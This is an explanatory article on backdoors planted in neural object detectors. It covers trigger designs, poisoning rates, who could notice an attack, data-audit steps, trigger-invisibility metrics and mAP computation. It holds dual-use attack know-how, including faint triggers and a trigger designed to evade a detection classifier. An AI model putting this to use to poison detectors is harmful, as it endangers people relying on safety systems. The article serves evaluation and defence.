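# Concealment of backdoors in object detectors and how to evaluate it

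## What a detector backdoor does and from whom it is hidden

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a list of the objects in it. For each object, it gives a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and medical imaging all use detectors. A backdoor in a detector is behaviour that someone planted during training. It stays dormant until the picture contains a trigger, which is a chosen pattern, object or arrangement of objects. The detector then misses an object, gives it the wrong class, or draws a box where there is no object.

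Papers that present such attacks usually also claim that the backdoor is hidden. Their evidence is that the backdoored detector scores about as well as a clean one on ordinary test images. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which measures how accurately a detector identifies and locates objects. The strength of this evidence depends on whom the backdoor must be hidden from.

### One street picture, start to finish

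A photograph of a crossing might show a pedestrian, a parked car and a stop sign. The detector's final list should then have three entries, but the network starts with thousands of candidate boxes spread over the whole picture, most of them useless.

Detectors commonly produce candidate boxes in one of two ways. A two-stage detector begins with template boxes of several sizes and shapes, called anchors, at regular positions. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives 20,000 anchors as a typical figure. A first sub-network, which *Faster R-CNN* (2015) introduced as the region proposal network, adjusts these boxes and gives each an "objectness" score, which measures whether it contains any object. A second part of the network then scores the remaining boxes, called proposals, for every class. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, skip the proposals and predict boxes and class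 scores directly. The dense output of the model in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) has 8,400 candidates per picture, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class.

Several candidate boxes will cover the same pedestrian. Suppose three of them have "person" as their best class, with confidence 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces them to one. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best box still left. *Soft-NMS* (2017) describes the usual version, which treats each class separately, and explains that without NMS, every extra box on the pedestrian would count as a false detection. After NMS and a confidence cut-off, the output is one person, one car and one stop sign.

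The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}$$

Suppose the true box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. Under the rule that Zeng and colleagues state, a prediction matches a real object if the class is right and the IoU reaches a chosen threshold. The shifted box, if its class is right, therefore counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

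Some detectors do not use NMS. YOLO26 has a second output path that yields one box per object directly, and DETR, a transformer-based detector, never needed the step. Evaluators should know whether a detector uses NMS, because some backdoors depend on it. *Phantom*, a 2026 paper, describes an attack that manipulates the competition between overlapping boxes, and reports that it fails on detectors without NMS. With NMS, a user of the final output never sees the discarded candidate boxes, but anyone with access to the earlier stage can count them.

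### Labels, triggers and poisoning

A detector learns from annotated pictures. Each annotation gives an object's class and the coordinates of two opposite corners of its box, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the annotations. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some of the training pictures and falsifying their annotations. The detector then learns to link the trigger to the false answer, just as it learns to link the shape of a car to the class "car". The poisoning rate is the share of training pictures that the attacker has altered. Because the remaining pictures have correct annotations, the detector still works normally when the trigger is absent.

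*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) adapted this idea from image classification, where a model gives one label to a whole picture, and defined four effects a backdoor can have on a detector. Its main experiments used a small chessboard patch as the trigger and "person" as the target class.

| Effect | Example | Change to the annotations | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A patch on an empty motorway yields a "person", and a self-driving car brakes for nobody | An extra box at the patch | 10% |
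| Regional misclassification | An intruder's car with a patch on it comes out as "person" at a guarded gate | Boxes stay in place, but their class becomes "person" | 30% |
| Global misclassification | One patch in the corner of the picture turns every car and sign on the road into a "person" | Every box gets the class "person" | 30% |
| Object disappearance | A pedestrian with a patch gets no box, and the car drives on | The boxes of the target class go | 20% |

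Other researchers have since added more effects. One variant of *Phantom* keeps the predicted class correct but moves the box off the object. Detector Collapse, an attack from 2024, uses a single trigger to make a detector miss objects, or report ones that aren't there, across the whole scene. An evaluator who tests only for the original four effects can therefore miss a backdoor with a different effect.

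### Ways in for an attacker

The attacker in Chan and colleagues' scenario publishes a poisoned dataset on the internet but has no part in the training, and so cannot check whether the finished detector still scores well on clean images. Some attackers control the images but not their labels, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls "clean-label" poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST considers this threat model more realistic, though such attacks typically need more poisoned samples. According to *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 attack on detectors by Cheng and colleagues achieved both disappearance and generation by altering only the images.

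An annotation contractor, by contrast, can move, delete or relabel boxes but cannot change the images. The trigger must therefore be something already in the images, such as two overlapping everyday objects. *Phantom* uses such a trigger, and three of its four variants add boxes to the annotations. But the attack also adds a term to the training objective, so a contractor could not carry it out as published.

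An attacker who trains the model has the most freedom. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who introduced backdoor poisoning in *BadNets*, considered one customer who outsources training and another who downloads a finished model and adapts it. In the first case, the trainer can add poisoned data, change the training settings or write the network's weights by hand, as long as the model has the agreed architecture and meets the agreed accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues assume that attackers have the same power over detectors. They justify this by noting that companies often train on outside platforms or start from weights supplied by others.

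Training a downloaded model further on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on a poisoned version of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, and then on clean pictures from the smaller PASCAL VOC dataset. The generation trigger still worked in 93.8% of cases and the disappearance trigger in 63.0%. The success rate for regional misclassification fell to 18.1%, which they attribute to classes that look different in the two datasets.

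There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. The real cases of poisoning that NIST lists involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, not object detectors. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them.

### Four people who might notice

The **data auditor** has the training pictures and their annotations, but may never handle the trained detector. The auditor can look for odd patches, boxes that do not fit their objects, and objects without boxes. These checks assume that the detector was trained on the same files. A dishonest trainer can train on a poisoned private copy and leave the customer's files unchanged.

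The **buyer** has the finished detector and some test pictures. In Gu and colleagues' account, the buyer judges a model only by its accuracy on held-out data and accepts it if that accuracy is at least $a^*$, a threshold based on a contract, experience or a simpler model trained in-house. The attacker never sees the held-out pictures but does not need to, because they will hardly ever contain the trigger. Without the trigger, the backdoor stays dormant and the accuracy looks normal. For a detector, accuracy is measured as mAP. In most attack papers, concealment means concealment from this buyer.

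A **specialist** examines the detector itself before anyone deploys it. The specialist's access varies widely. Some methods require the weights, but the method in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needs only the candidate boxes before NMS, a small set of clean images and a count of how often each class occurs in the training data.

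The last party is the **operator**, who watches the detector at work. Zeng and colleagues describe the most limited version of this role, in which the operator can submit images and read the resulting boxes and scores but has no training data, no weights and no idea what the trigger might be. The operator is also the one watching when the attacker eventually shows the trigger. Whether anything looks wrong then depends on the backdoor's effect. A phantom pedestrian on an empty motorway, or a street in which every car is labelled "person", is obvious to anyone comparing the video with the boxes. A disappearance is much harder to catch, because a log that omits a pedestrian looks the same as the log of an empty street.

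Operators can get help from Detector Cleanse, a run-time check proposed by Chan and colleagues. It blends pieces of clean objects into each predicted box and measures how widely the class probabilities spread. The spread stays within a normal range for an ordinary object. With a trigger, it tends to be too narrow because the attacker's class survives the blending, or too wide in disappearance attacks. In tests on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures for each effect, the check sorted between 82.6% and 91.0% correctly at the middle of its three settings. That would be useful for a sample of suspicious frames, but nearly every frame from a live camera is clean, so even a few false alarms per hundred pictures would far outnumber the real ones.

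### Concealment as a claim with three blanks

The claim that a backdoor is concealed is therefore incomplete unless it names the observer, what the observer has access to, and which test the observer uses. Written out in full, the usual claim in an attack paper is that the backdoor is hidden from a buyer who has the detector's final output on clean images and compares mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. That may well be true, but it doesn't cover the other three people, or the same buyer using a different test.

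Cryptographers have a strict version of this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if an observer with realistic computing power cannot tell the models that come out of the backdoored training from those that come out of honest training. They then vary the access. A white-box observer receives the complete description of the model, weights included. A black-box observer can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A third observer gets nothing but averages over the data, such as the expected loss, and for this one the backdoor is undetectable if

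$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[q(h(X),Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q(\tilde h(X),Y)\big]\,\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every statistic $q$ on an agreed list, where $h$ is the honest model, $\tilde h$ the backdoored one, $X$ an input, $Y$ its true label and $\varepsilon$ a small tolerance. A buyer who compares two mAP figures is in nearly the same position as this third observer. (The fit is loose, because mAP ranks all the detections of a class together and is not a plain average over pictures.) So the customary evidence for concealment concerns the observer with the least to go on.

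The same paper describes a backdoor that is hidden from one observer but open to another. Its first construction gives a model an extra component that checks the input for a secret digital signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an observer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different outputs. An observer who can inspect the model's internals may find the component. A second construction, for certain simple networks, stays hidden even from an observer with the network's full description. Both results are about classifiers, and they do not show that the backdoors in published detector attacks are nearly as well hidden.

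The evidence for detectors is experimental. Wang and colleagues assembled 216 backdoored detectors and 72 clean ones. They kept a backdoored detector only if its mAP at IoU 0.5 was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones, so a buyer who required only 0.6 on clean images would have accepted all 216. The researchers then ran clean images through each detector, counted the classes among the candidate boxes before NMS, and compared the proportions with those in the training data. The proportions had shifted in the backdoored detectors, and this test alone classified 96.99% of the detectors correctly, averaged over twelve combinations of attack, dataset and architecture. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same detectors. Still, a specialist with a few hundred clean images and no access to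 the weights could have detected most of the backdoors that the buyer's test missed.

A specialist with more access could have done worse. Wang and colleagues also tested the same detectors with ODSCAN, an earlier method that uses the model's internals to try to reconstruct the trigger, and it classified every backdoored detector as clean. ODSCAN searches for a local, single-coloured patch that turns one particular class into another, but the attacks in this collection affect the whole scene. Whether these backdoors were hidden from model inspection therefore depended on which of the two tests was used.

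In Chan and colleagues' experiment with regional misclassification, three in ten training images contained the patch, and every object in those images was labelled "person", whether it was a sofa, a horse or a bus. A buyer who tested the finished detector on clean images would have seen no sign of this, but a data auditor would probably have found it after opening a dozen files.

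## Checking the training images and labels

That auditor would have had an easy job, because the attack put a patch in the images and a false class in the annotation files. Some other attacks change only the labels and rely on a trigger already in the scene, while others add something to the images and leave every label correct. An auditor who checks only the images or only the labels can therefore pass a badly poisoned dataset.

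### Marks in the labels

An attacker who can edit the annotations can delete, add or relabel a box. Deletions and additions change the number of boxes, so the simplest check, as Cheng, Hu and Cheng note in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), is to count the objects in a picture and compare the result with its annotation file. In the generation attack by Chan and colleagues, for instance, a picture of a street with six real objects has seven boxes. The extra box is labelled "person" and surrounds a patch nine pixels wide.

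Renaming leaves the number of boxes unchanged, but it can shift the class totals. Suppose 30% of the boxes in a clean dataset are labeled "person". If an attacker relabels every box in 30% of the images as "person", the share rises to 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 51%. An auditor who knows roughly what the data should contain would notice the increase without looking at the images.

A script can find some alterations. In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) carefully hid a faint trigger in the training images but set the width and height of the boxes in those images to zero. No real object has a box of zero size, so one line of code would list every poisoned file.

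Most label poisoning is harder to tell from honest error. Annotators of large datasets overlook small objects and confuse similar classes, and a deleted box looks the same as a forgotten one. Poisoned labels differ from honest errors in that they share a feature. A few dozen unlabelled pedestrians are normal in a large dataset, but suspicious if they all stand beside the same sticker. The shared feature may also be something ordinary, as in *CIS-BA* (2025), where one trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. Nobody has edited those pictures, so inspecting the pixels reveals nothing.

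### Marks in the pictures

Cheng and colleagues' own attack, by contrast, is clean-label. All the labels are correct, so the number of objects listed in each annotation file still matches the number visible. For a disappearance backdoor, they scatter small noise patches over the background, outside all the boxes. The detector learns to treat the patch as background and later overlooks an object that carries one. For a generation backdoor, they put the patch in the middle of every object of one class, and the detector learns to report that class wherever the patch appears.

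Cheng and colleagues argue that human inspectors would find a clean-label attack harder to spot than false annotations. This is plausible for an inspector who compares labels with pictures, but they did not test it on people. Their standard triggers are fully opaque squares of noise, five to a picture in the disappearance attack, and anyone who opened an affected picture could see them. "Clean-label" describes only the annotations, so a clean-label attack can still be obvious in the pictures.

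Shin (2024), in *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection*, hides the mark in the picture instead and falsifies the labels. A neural network generates a slightly different disturbance for each picture, and a mask confines it to selected regions. Each pixel changes by at most 0.02 for Faster R-CNN and 0.01 for two YOLO models. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these limits are about 5 and 2.5 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Shin warns that on a plain background, the boundary between altered and unaltered pixels can look unnatural, so a disturbance confined to one region has to be fainter than one that covers the whole picture.

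### Measuring how faint a trigger is

Researchers usually support the claim that a trigger is invisible by comparing the poisoned picture with its original. The most direct way is a residual map, which subtracts one picture from the other pixel by pixel and displays the difference. Three scores each reduce the comparison to a single number.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in the form that *3S-Attack* (2025) gives, is

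$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{MAX}^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. Shin reports no PSNR, but the caps imply a minimum. If every pixel changed by the full 0.02, the MSE would be 0.0004 and the PSNR 34 dB. For a cap of 0.01 it would be 40 dB.

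The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average pixel value of each picture, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two pictures. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are near zero. Identical pictures score 1. Software normally calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

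Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two pictures through a trained neural network and measures how much its internal responses to them differ. Identical pictures score 0. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) was an early paper to define a trigger's invisibility using LPIPS.

*FBAO*, an undated paper by Wang, Shen and colleagues in Lancaster University's repository, has the fullest comparison for detectors. They generate new random noise for each picture as the trigger, mix it into the frequency content of the region around an object, and change the object's label. They measured 1,000 pictures each from COCO and PASCAL VOC with this trigger, with Chan and colleagues' chessboard trigger, and with FIBA, an older trigger that covers the whole picture.

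| Trigger | PSNR, COCO | SSIM, COCO | PSNR, VOC | SSIM, VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, weight 0.10 (used in the main attack) | 35.2 dB | 0.947 | 36.6 dB | 0.950 |
| Noise, weight 0.30 | 30.4 dB | 0.892 | 28.1 dB | 0.844 |
| Chessboard on each object | 30.2 dB | 0.962 | 33.0 dB | 0.989 |
| One chessboard in the corner | 31.7 dB | 0.969 | 32.3 dB | 0.992 |
| FIBA | 25.3 dB | 0.694 | 25.5 dB | 0.717 |

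Wang, Shen and colleagues take 30 dB as the level above which people can hardly see a distortion, and conclude that their noise is well hidden. The chessboards are also above 30 dB on both datasets, and they have a higher SSIM than the noise at every weight. By these scores the chessboards would count as invisible too, but they stand out plainly in the paper's residual maps.

PSNR averages the error over the whole picture. A 30 × 30 pixel patch covers 0.22% of a 640 × 640 picture. If the patch shifts each pixel it covers by half the full brightness range, the PSNR is 32.6 dB. Shifting every pixel in the picture by 6 steps out of 255 gives the same PSNR. Most people would see the patch at once but wouldn't notice the smaller shift.

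LPIPS seems to have the same weakness. *I2I Backdoor* (2024), which attacks networks that turn one image into another, compared seven trigger types. The visible patch had the lowest (best) LPIPS, between 0.004 and 0.007, while Gaussian noise scored between 0.05 and 0.08. The paper suggests that LPIPS may be less sensitive to small local changes.

There is also no agreed threshold. *IU* (2026), which does not concern detectors, describes a trigger at 28 dB as minimally visible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), which is on image classifiers, counts an SSIM above 0.49 as high. Every trigger in the table would meet that threshold.

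A more basic problem is that all these measures require the original picture, which auditors rarely have. When they do have it, they hardly need a similarity score, because any unexplained difference between the two files, however faint, is evidence of tampering. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are proxies for whether someone who sees only the poisoned picture would notice anything.

### Tests with human inspectors

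Two studies of image classifiers tested whether people could spot backdoored images. *WaNet* (2021) describes an attack that warps the picture slightly instead of adding a pattern. Its test used 25 photographs of traffic signs and a backdoored copy of each. Forty people first learned how the attack works and then judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine. They mistook 38.6% of the backdoored images for genuine ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With older kinds of trigger, they were wrong on at most 7.7% of all the images, backdoored and genuine.

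*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) instead had twenty people pick the poisoned image from each group of five, after briefing them on what triggers tend to look like. They did no better than guessing, which is wrong 80% of the time.

Neither result transfers easily to detectors. A photograph of a street is larger and busier than a cropped traffic sign, which makes a small mark harder to find, although the unnatural edges that Shin describes could make the mark easier to spot. The participants also knew that a fifth or a half of the images were poisoned, and an auditor who suspects nothing will look less closely. There seems to be no comparable test for detector triggers. Shin, Cheng and colleagues, and Wang, Shen and colleagues all argue that their attacks would escape human inspection, but none reports asking anyone to inspect the images.

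### Poisoning rates and sample sizes

An auditor will miss even a visible trigger if they open none of the poisoned images. If a share $p$ of the images is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one poisoned image with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The table gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of this. It includes the attack in *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a photographed mug as its trigger.

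| Attack | Effect | Poisoning rate | Pictures to open | Who trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Generation | 10% | 29 | Victim |
| Chan and colleagues | Disappearance | 20% | 14 | Victim |
| Chan and colleagues | Misclassification, regional or global | 30% | 9 | Victim |
| Cheng and colleagues | Generation of "hair dryer" | 0.16% | 1,871 | Victim |
| Cheng and colleagues | Disappearance, YOLO models | 10% | 29 | Victim |
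| Cheng and colleagues | Disappearance, DETR and Faster R-CNN | 100% | 1 | Victim |
| Li and colleagues | Disappearance | 20% | 14 | Victim |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues | Misclassification | 20% | 14 | Victim |
| Dunnett and colleagues | Disappearance or misclassification | 50% | 5 | Attacker |
| Liu and colleagues | Misclassification | 30% | 9 | Attacker |
| Liu and colleagues | Disappearance | 70% | 3 | Attacker |

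These sample sizes assume that the auditor recognises every poisoned picture they inspect. At the six-in-ten success rate of the *WaNet* participants, the auditor would need to inspect 48 pictures instead of 29.

A high poisoning rate is a risk to the attacker only if someone else sees the data. Chan and colleagues' attacker publishes the dataset, so a rate of 30% could lead to discovery. Liu and colleagues' attacker trains the detector and hands over only the result. The customer never receives the training images, so even if 70% of them contain the same mug, the rate doesn't measure how well the backdoor is concealed. The same is true of Dunnett and colleagues' rate of 50%.

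The poisoning rates are also not strictly comparable. In Dunnett and colleagues' attack, each poisoned picture contains exactly one poisoned object. COCO has about 118,000 training pictures and 860,000 objects, so poisoning half of the pictures would poison only about 7% of the objects. Dunnett and colleagues point out that other researchers count poisoned objects instead of pictures, and that one attack defines the rate as the probability of adding a fake object to an empty part of the scene. An auditor should therefore check how each paper defines its rate.

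Attacks can succeed at low poisoning rates, but only down to a point. Cheng and colleagues' disappearance attack succeeded 93.5% of the time with 10% of the pictures poisoned, 92.6% with 5% and 43.9% with 1%. In *CIS-BA*, success levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%. But in Li and colleagues' experiments with YOLOv5, a rate of 1% had almost no effect. The trigger lowered mAP at IoU 0.5 by 3.7%, compared with 3.5% for a detector trained on clean data.

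The hair-dryer attack has the lowest rate in the table but would still be easy to find. Cheng and colleagues put a patch on every hair dryer in the training set, which affects about 190 pictures. A random sample will probably miss them all, but an auditor who opens a few pictures of each class would see the patch on the first hair dryer they opened. COCO has 80 classes, so three pictures per class comes to 240, far fewer than 1,871.

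### Faint triggers and real cameras

Researchers disagree about whether a trigger should be invisible. Shin says it must be, because people may inspect the images while the detector is in use. Liu and colleagues reply that a camera can barely capture a very faint pattern, and that lighting, printing and partly hidden surfaces will weaken it further. They recommend a visible object that belongs in the scene, such as a mug. Chan and colleagues had already given a similar reason for using a chessboard trigger in 2022, though they also wanted a simple baseline.

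Liu and colleagues' experiments do not test this argument. The experiments compared the mug with two older triggers, a half-transparent cartoon cat blended across the whole picture and a pattern of stripes. Averaged over six attack goals, the mug succeeded in 94.2% of cases, the cat in 64.6% and the stripes in 60.7%. But the cat is not faint, and Liu and colleagues class both patterns as visible. The main experiments also add every trigger digitally, including the mug, so they do not show how a camera affects a faint pattern.

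Dunnett and colleagues offer better evidence, although they used a plainly visible blue square. When they added the square digitally to pictures of traffic signs, their disappearance attack succeeded in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the detector. On photographs of real signs with a real square, it succeeded in 60% to 85%. The change of dataset may explain part of the drop, and one of the misclassification attacks they tested lost less than two percentage points. Still, if a solid blue square can lose a third of its effect, a trigger that changes pixels by only a few brightness steps would probably do worse, though none of these papers has tested this.

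The evidence for faint triggers is just as one-sided. Shin's attack succeeded in 87% to 99.9% of cases, but on image files that the attacker had altered directly. This shows a danger for systems that accept files from outsiders, but says little about whether the attack would work through a car's camera.

Li and colleagues avoid the choice by using two triggers. The training pictures contain only a faint one, and a separate visible pattern, designed to have the same effect, activates the backdoor in the finished detector. On YOLOv5, the faint trigger cut mAP at IoU 0.5 from 0.547 to 0.085, and the visible one cut it to 0.164. They too tested only digital pictures. Even so, the training set an auditor checks may not contain the pattern that will later appear in front of the camera.

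### The order of an audit

If the dataset derives from a public one, the auditor should first compare every file with the publisher's copy. This finds both faint and visible changes to pictures and labels, if the publisher's copy is clean. Resizing or recompression will slightly alter every picture. A residual map is useful in that case, because compression leaves differences throughout the picture, while most triggers in this section leave them in one place.

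The auditor should check the labels next, because a script can cover all of them. The script should list boxes with no area, boxes that extend beyond the picture, duplicates, and classes with an unexpected share of the total. The auditor can then run a detector from a trusted source to find objects that the annotations omit or name differently. The auditor should review these disagreements as a group and look for anything that recurs in the pictures, including ordinary objects and arrangements.

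Checking the images takes the most work. The auditor should open several from each class at full size and look at the backgrounds as well as the objects. Software can search for a small pattern that repeats across many images, but it will not find noise that differs from image to image. It can also look for unusual high-frequency content, which many triggers leave behind. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise such traces, then designed their faint trigger to evade it. The auditor still needs to find the trigger even if the images are filtered, since two standard noise filters reduced the success of Wang, Shen and colleagues' attack by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

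A dataset that passes all of these checks may still contain a faint trigger with correct labels, especially if there is no original to compare it with. It may also contain a few hundred false labels that are tied to an everyday scene and look like ordinary annotation mistakes. If the attacker trained the detector, as in the attacks by Shin, Dunnett and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, passing these checks is little evidence that the detector is clean, because the auditor may have seen different files from those used for training.

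## Computing mean average precision at several IoU thresholds

A buyer who cannot trust the training files can still run the detector on annotated test images and compute its mAP. The rules for computing mAP come from PASCAL VOC, a 20-class competition held yearly until 2012, and the later COCO benchmark. Each has its own published evaluation code, and the two can give different scores for the same detector.

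### Sorting and matching

Evaluators compute average precision (AP) for each class, then average the results. For "car", they collect every "car" box the detector produced across the test set and sort the boxes by confidence, highest first. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, who organised the VOC challenge, explain in their retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, that they use a ranking because it shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed objects without anyone having to decide how much worse one is than the other.

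The evaluation code then goes down the list and compares each box with the true cars in the same picture. A box is a true positive if its IoU with a true car reaches the threshold and no earlier box has matched that car. Otherwise it is a false positive. Any car still unmatched at the end is a false negative. Duplicates that NMS does not remove are therefore false positives, as Everingham and Winn (2007) state in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*.

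VOC requires the IoU to exceed 0.5, while the COCO evaluation code, by Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015), also accepts an IoU exactly equal to the threshold. VOC ignores objects that its annotators flagged as difficult, and COCO ignores boxes that mark a crowd. COCO also keeps only the 100 highest-scoring predicted boxes per class in each image.

After each box in the list, the code calculates two ratios from the true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) so far:

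$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{\text{number of true objects}}$$

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it has found.

Suppose a class has four true objects in the test set and the detector returns five boxes. The third box overlaps no object, and each of the other four overlaps a different one.

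| Box | Confidence | IoU | Result at 0.5 | Precision | Recall | Result at 0.75 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | TP | 1.00 | 0.25 | TP | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 | TP | 1.00 | 0.50 | FP | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.80 | none | FP | 0.67 | 0.50 | FP | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | TP | 0.75 | 0.75 | TP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | TP | 0.80 | 1.00 | FP | 0.40 | 0.50 |

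The detector's output is the same in both halves of the table, but boxes 2 and 5 change from true positives to false positives because the IoU threshold is different.

### From the curve to a single number

Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve. The raw curve zigzags, because precision drops at every false positive and recovers at the next hit. At a threshold of 0.5, it falls to 0.67 at the third box and then climbs back to 0.80. Both benchmarks flatten the zigzag by replacing the precision at each recall $r$ with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one:

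$$p_{\text{interp}}(r)=\max_{r'\ge r}\,p(r')$$

The result is a staircase that only goes down. AP is the area under it. At a threshold of 0.5, the staircase stays at 1.00 up to a recall of 0.5 and at 0.80 from there to the end, so

$$AP_{0.5}=0.5\times1.00+0.5\times0.80=0.90$$

At 0.75, it is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, then 0.50 up to a recall of 0.5. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector never finds the other two objects accurately enough:

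$$AP_{0.75}=0.25\times1.00+0.25\times0.50=0.375$$

A box that fails the threshold counts as a false positive, which lowers precision, and the object it was meant for becomes a false negative, which lowers recall. AP therefore falls by more than half in the example, even though half of the objects still have a good box.

In the example, the detector found all four objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 80% of its boxes were correct, but its AP is 0.90. Liu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe mAP as the proportion of objects that a detector finds, locates and classifies correctly.

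Evaluators should compute AP before applying the deployed detector's confidence cut-off. In the example, a confidence cut-off of 0.5 would remove the fifth box and lower AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 from 0.90 to 0.69. A buyer who scores the final output of a deployed system may therefore get a lower AP than the seller did, even if nobody has tampered with the detector.

### Three interpolation rules

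The calculation above, called all-point interpolation, uses every recall value at which the staircase changes. VOC adopted it in 2010. Until then, its code averaged the staircase's height at only eleven recall values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). COCO's code does the same with 101 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2012), VOC made the change to measure AP more precisely and to separate methods with low AP. The older rule is especially crude when AP is low because it always includes the staircase's height at a recall of 0, which is the best precision that the detector reaches anywhere. Suppose a detector finds one object out of 1,000 and makes no other detections in that class. Its precision is 1, so the eleven-point rule gives it an AP of 1/11, or 0.091.

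| Rule | Example at 0.5 | Example at 0.75 | One object found out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven points (VOC until 2009) | 0.909 | 0.409 | 0.091 |
| All points (VOC from 2010) | 0.900 | 0.375 | 0.001 |
| 101 points (COCO) | 0.901 | 0.381 | 0.010 |

The last column matters for disappearance backdoors. If a trigger made the detector miss all but one object in a class, the AP could still be 9% under the eleven-point rule, which a reader might take as a sign that the backdoor only partly worked.

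The older eleven-point rule is still in use. The evaluation code in Detectron2, a library for object detection, contains both VOC rules and a switch between them. MMEval, another toolkit, uses the full area unless the user asks for eleven points, but its documentation gives eleven points as the default for VOC2007. Two papers that both report "mAP@0.5 on VOC2007" may therefore have used different rules. The differences usually shrink with thousands of objects, because the precision-recall curve then has many small steps, but they may not disappear.

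### How far off a box can be

An IoU threshold sets how well a predicted box must fit the true box. A predicted box of 100 by 100 pixels that is the right size but 20 pixels too far to one side has an IoU of 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.667, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.75.

If the predicted box is off by a fraction $d$ of its width, the IoU is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

and the largest shift that still reaches a threshold $t$ is $d=(1-t)/(1+t)$.

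| IoU threshold | Largest sideways shift | For a box 100 pixels wide | For a box 20 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33.3% of the width | 33 pixels | 6.7 pixels |
| 0.75 | 14.3% | 14 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 2.6 pixels | 0.5 pixels |

Horizontal and vertical errors combine. If a box of the right size is shifted by the same fraction of its width and height, that fraction can be at most 7.4% for the box to pass an IoU threshold of 0.75. A box with the right centre but sides 20% too long has an IoU of 1/1.2², or 0.694, and fails at that threshold.

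A box can miss a third of a pedestrian and still count as fully correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. At 0.95, the permitted error may be no larger than the error in the hand-drawn true box, especially for a distant object.

### Averaging over thresholds and classes

COCO's main score averages AP over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the example, with all-point interpolation, AP is 0.90 at the two lowest thresholds, 0.69 at 0.60 and 0.65, 0.375 from 0.70 to 0.80, 0.25 at 0.85 and 0.90, and zero at 0.95. The average is 0.48. COCO counts a box as a match if its IoU equals the threshold, while VOC requires the IoU to exceed it. Under VOC's rule, boxes 1 and 5 would each fail at one more threshold and the average would be 0.43. Exact ties are rare with real boxes.

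The last step is to average AP over classes, which gives mAP. COCO's guide, *COCO detection evaluation metric*, lists the scores as AP, so a reader has to check whether a reported AP covers one class or all of them. The guide names the ten-threshold average as the primary metric of the COCO challenge and AP at 0.5 as the PASCAL VOC metric.

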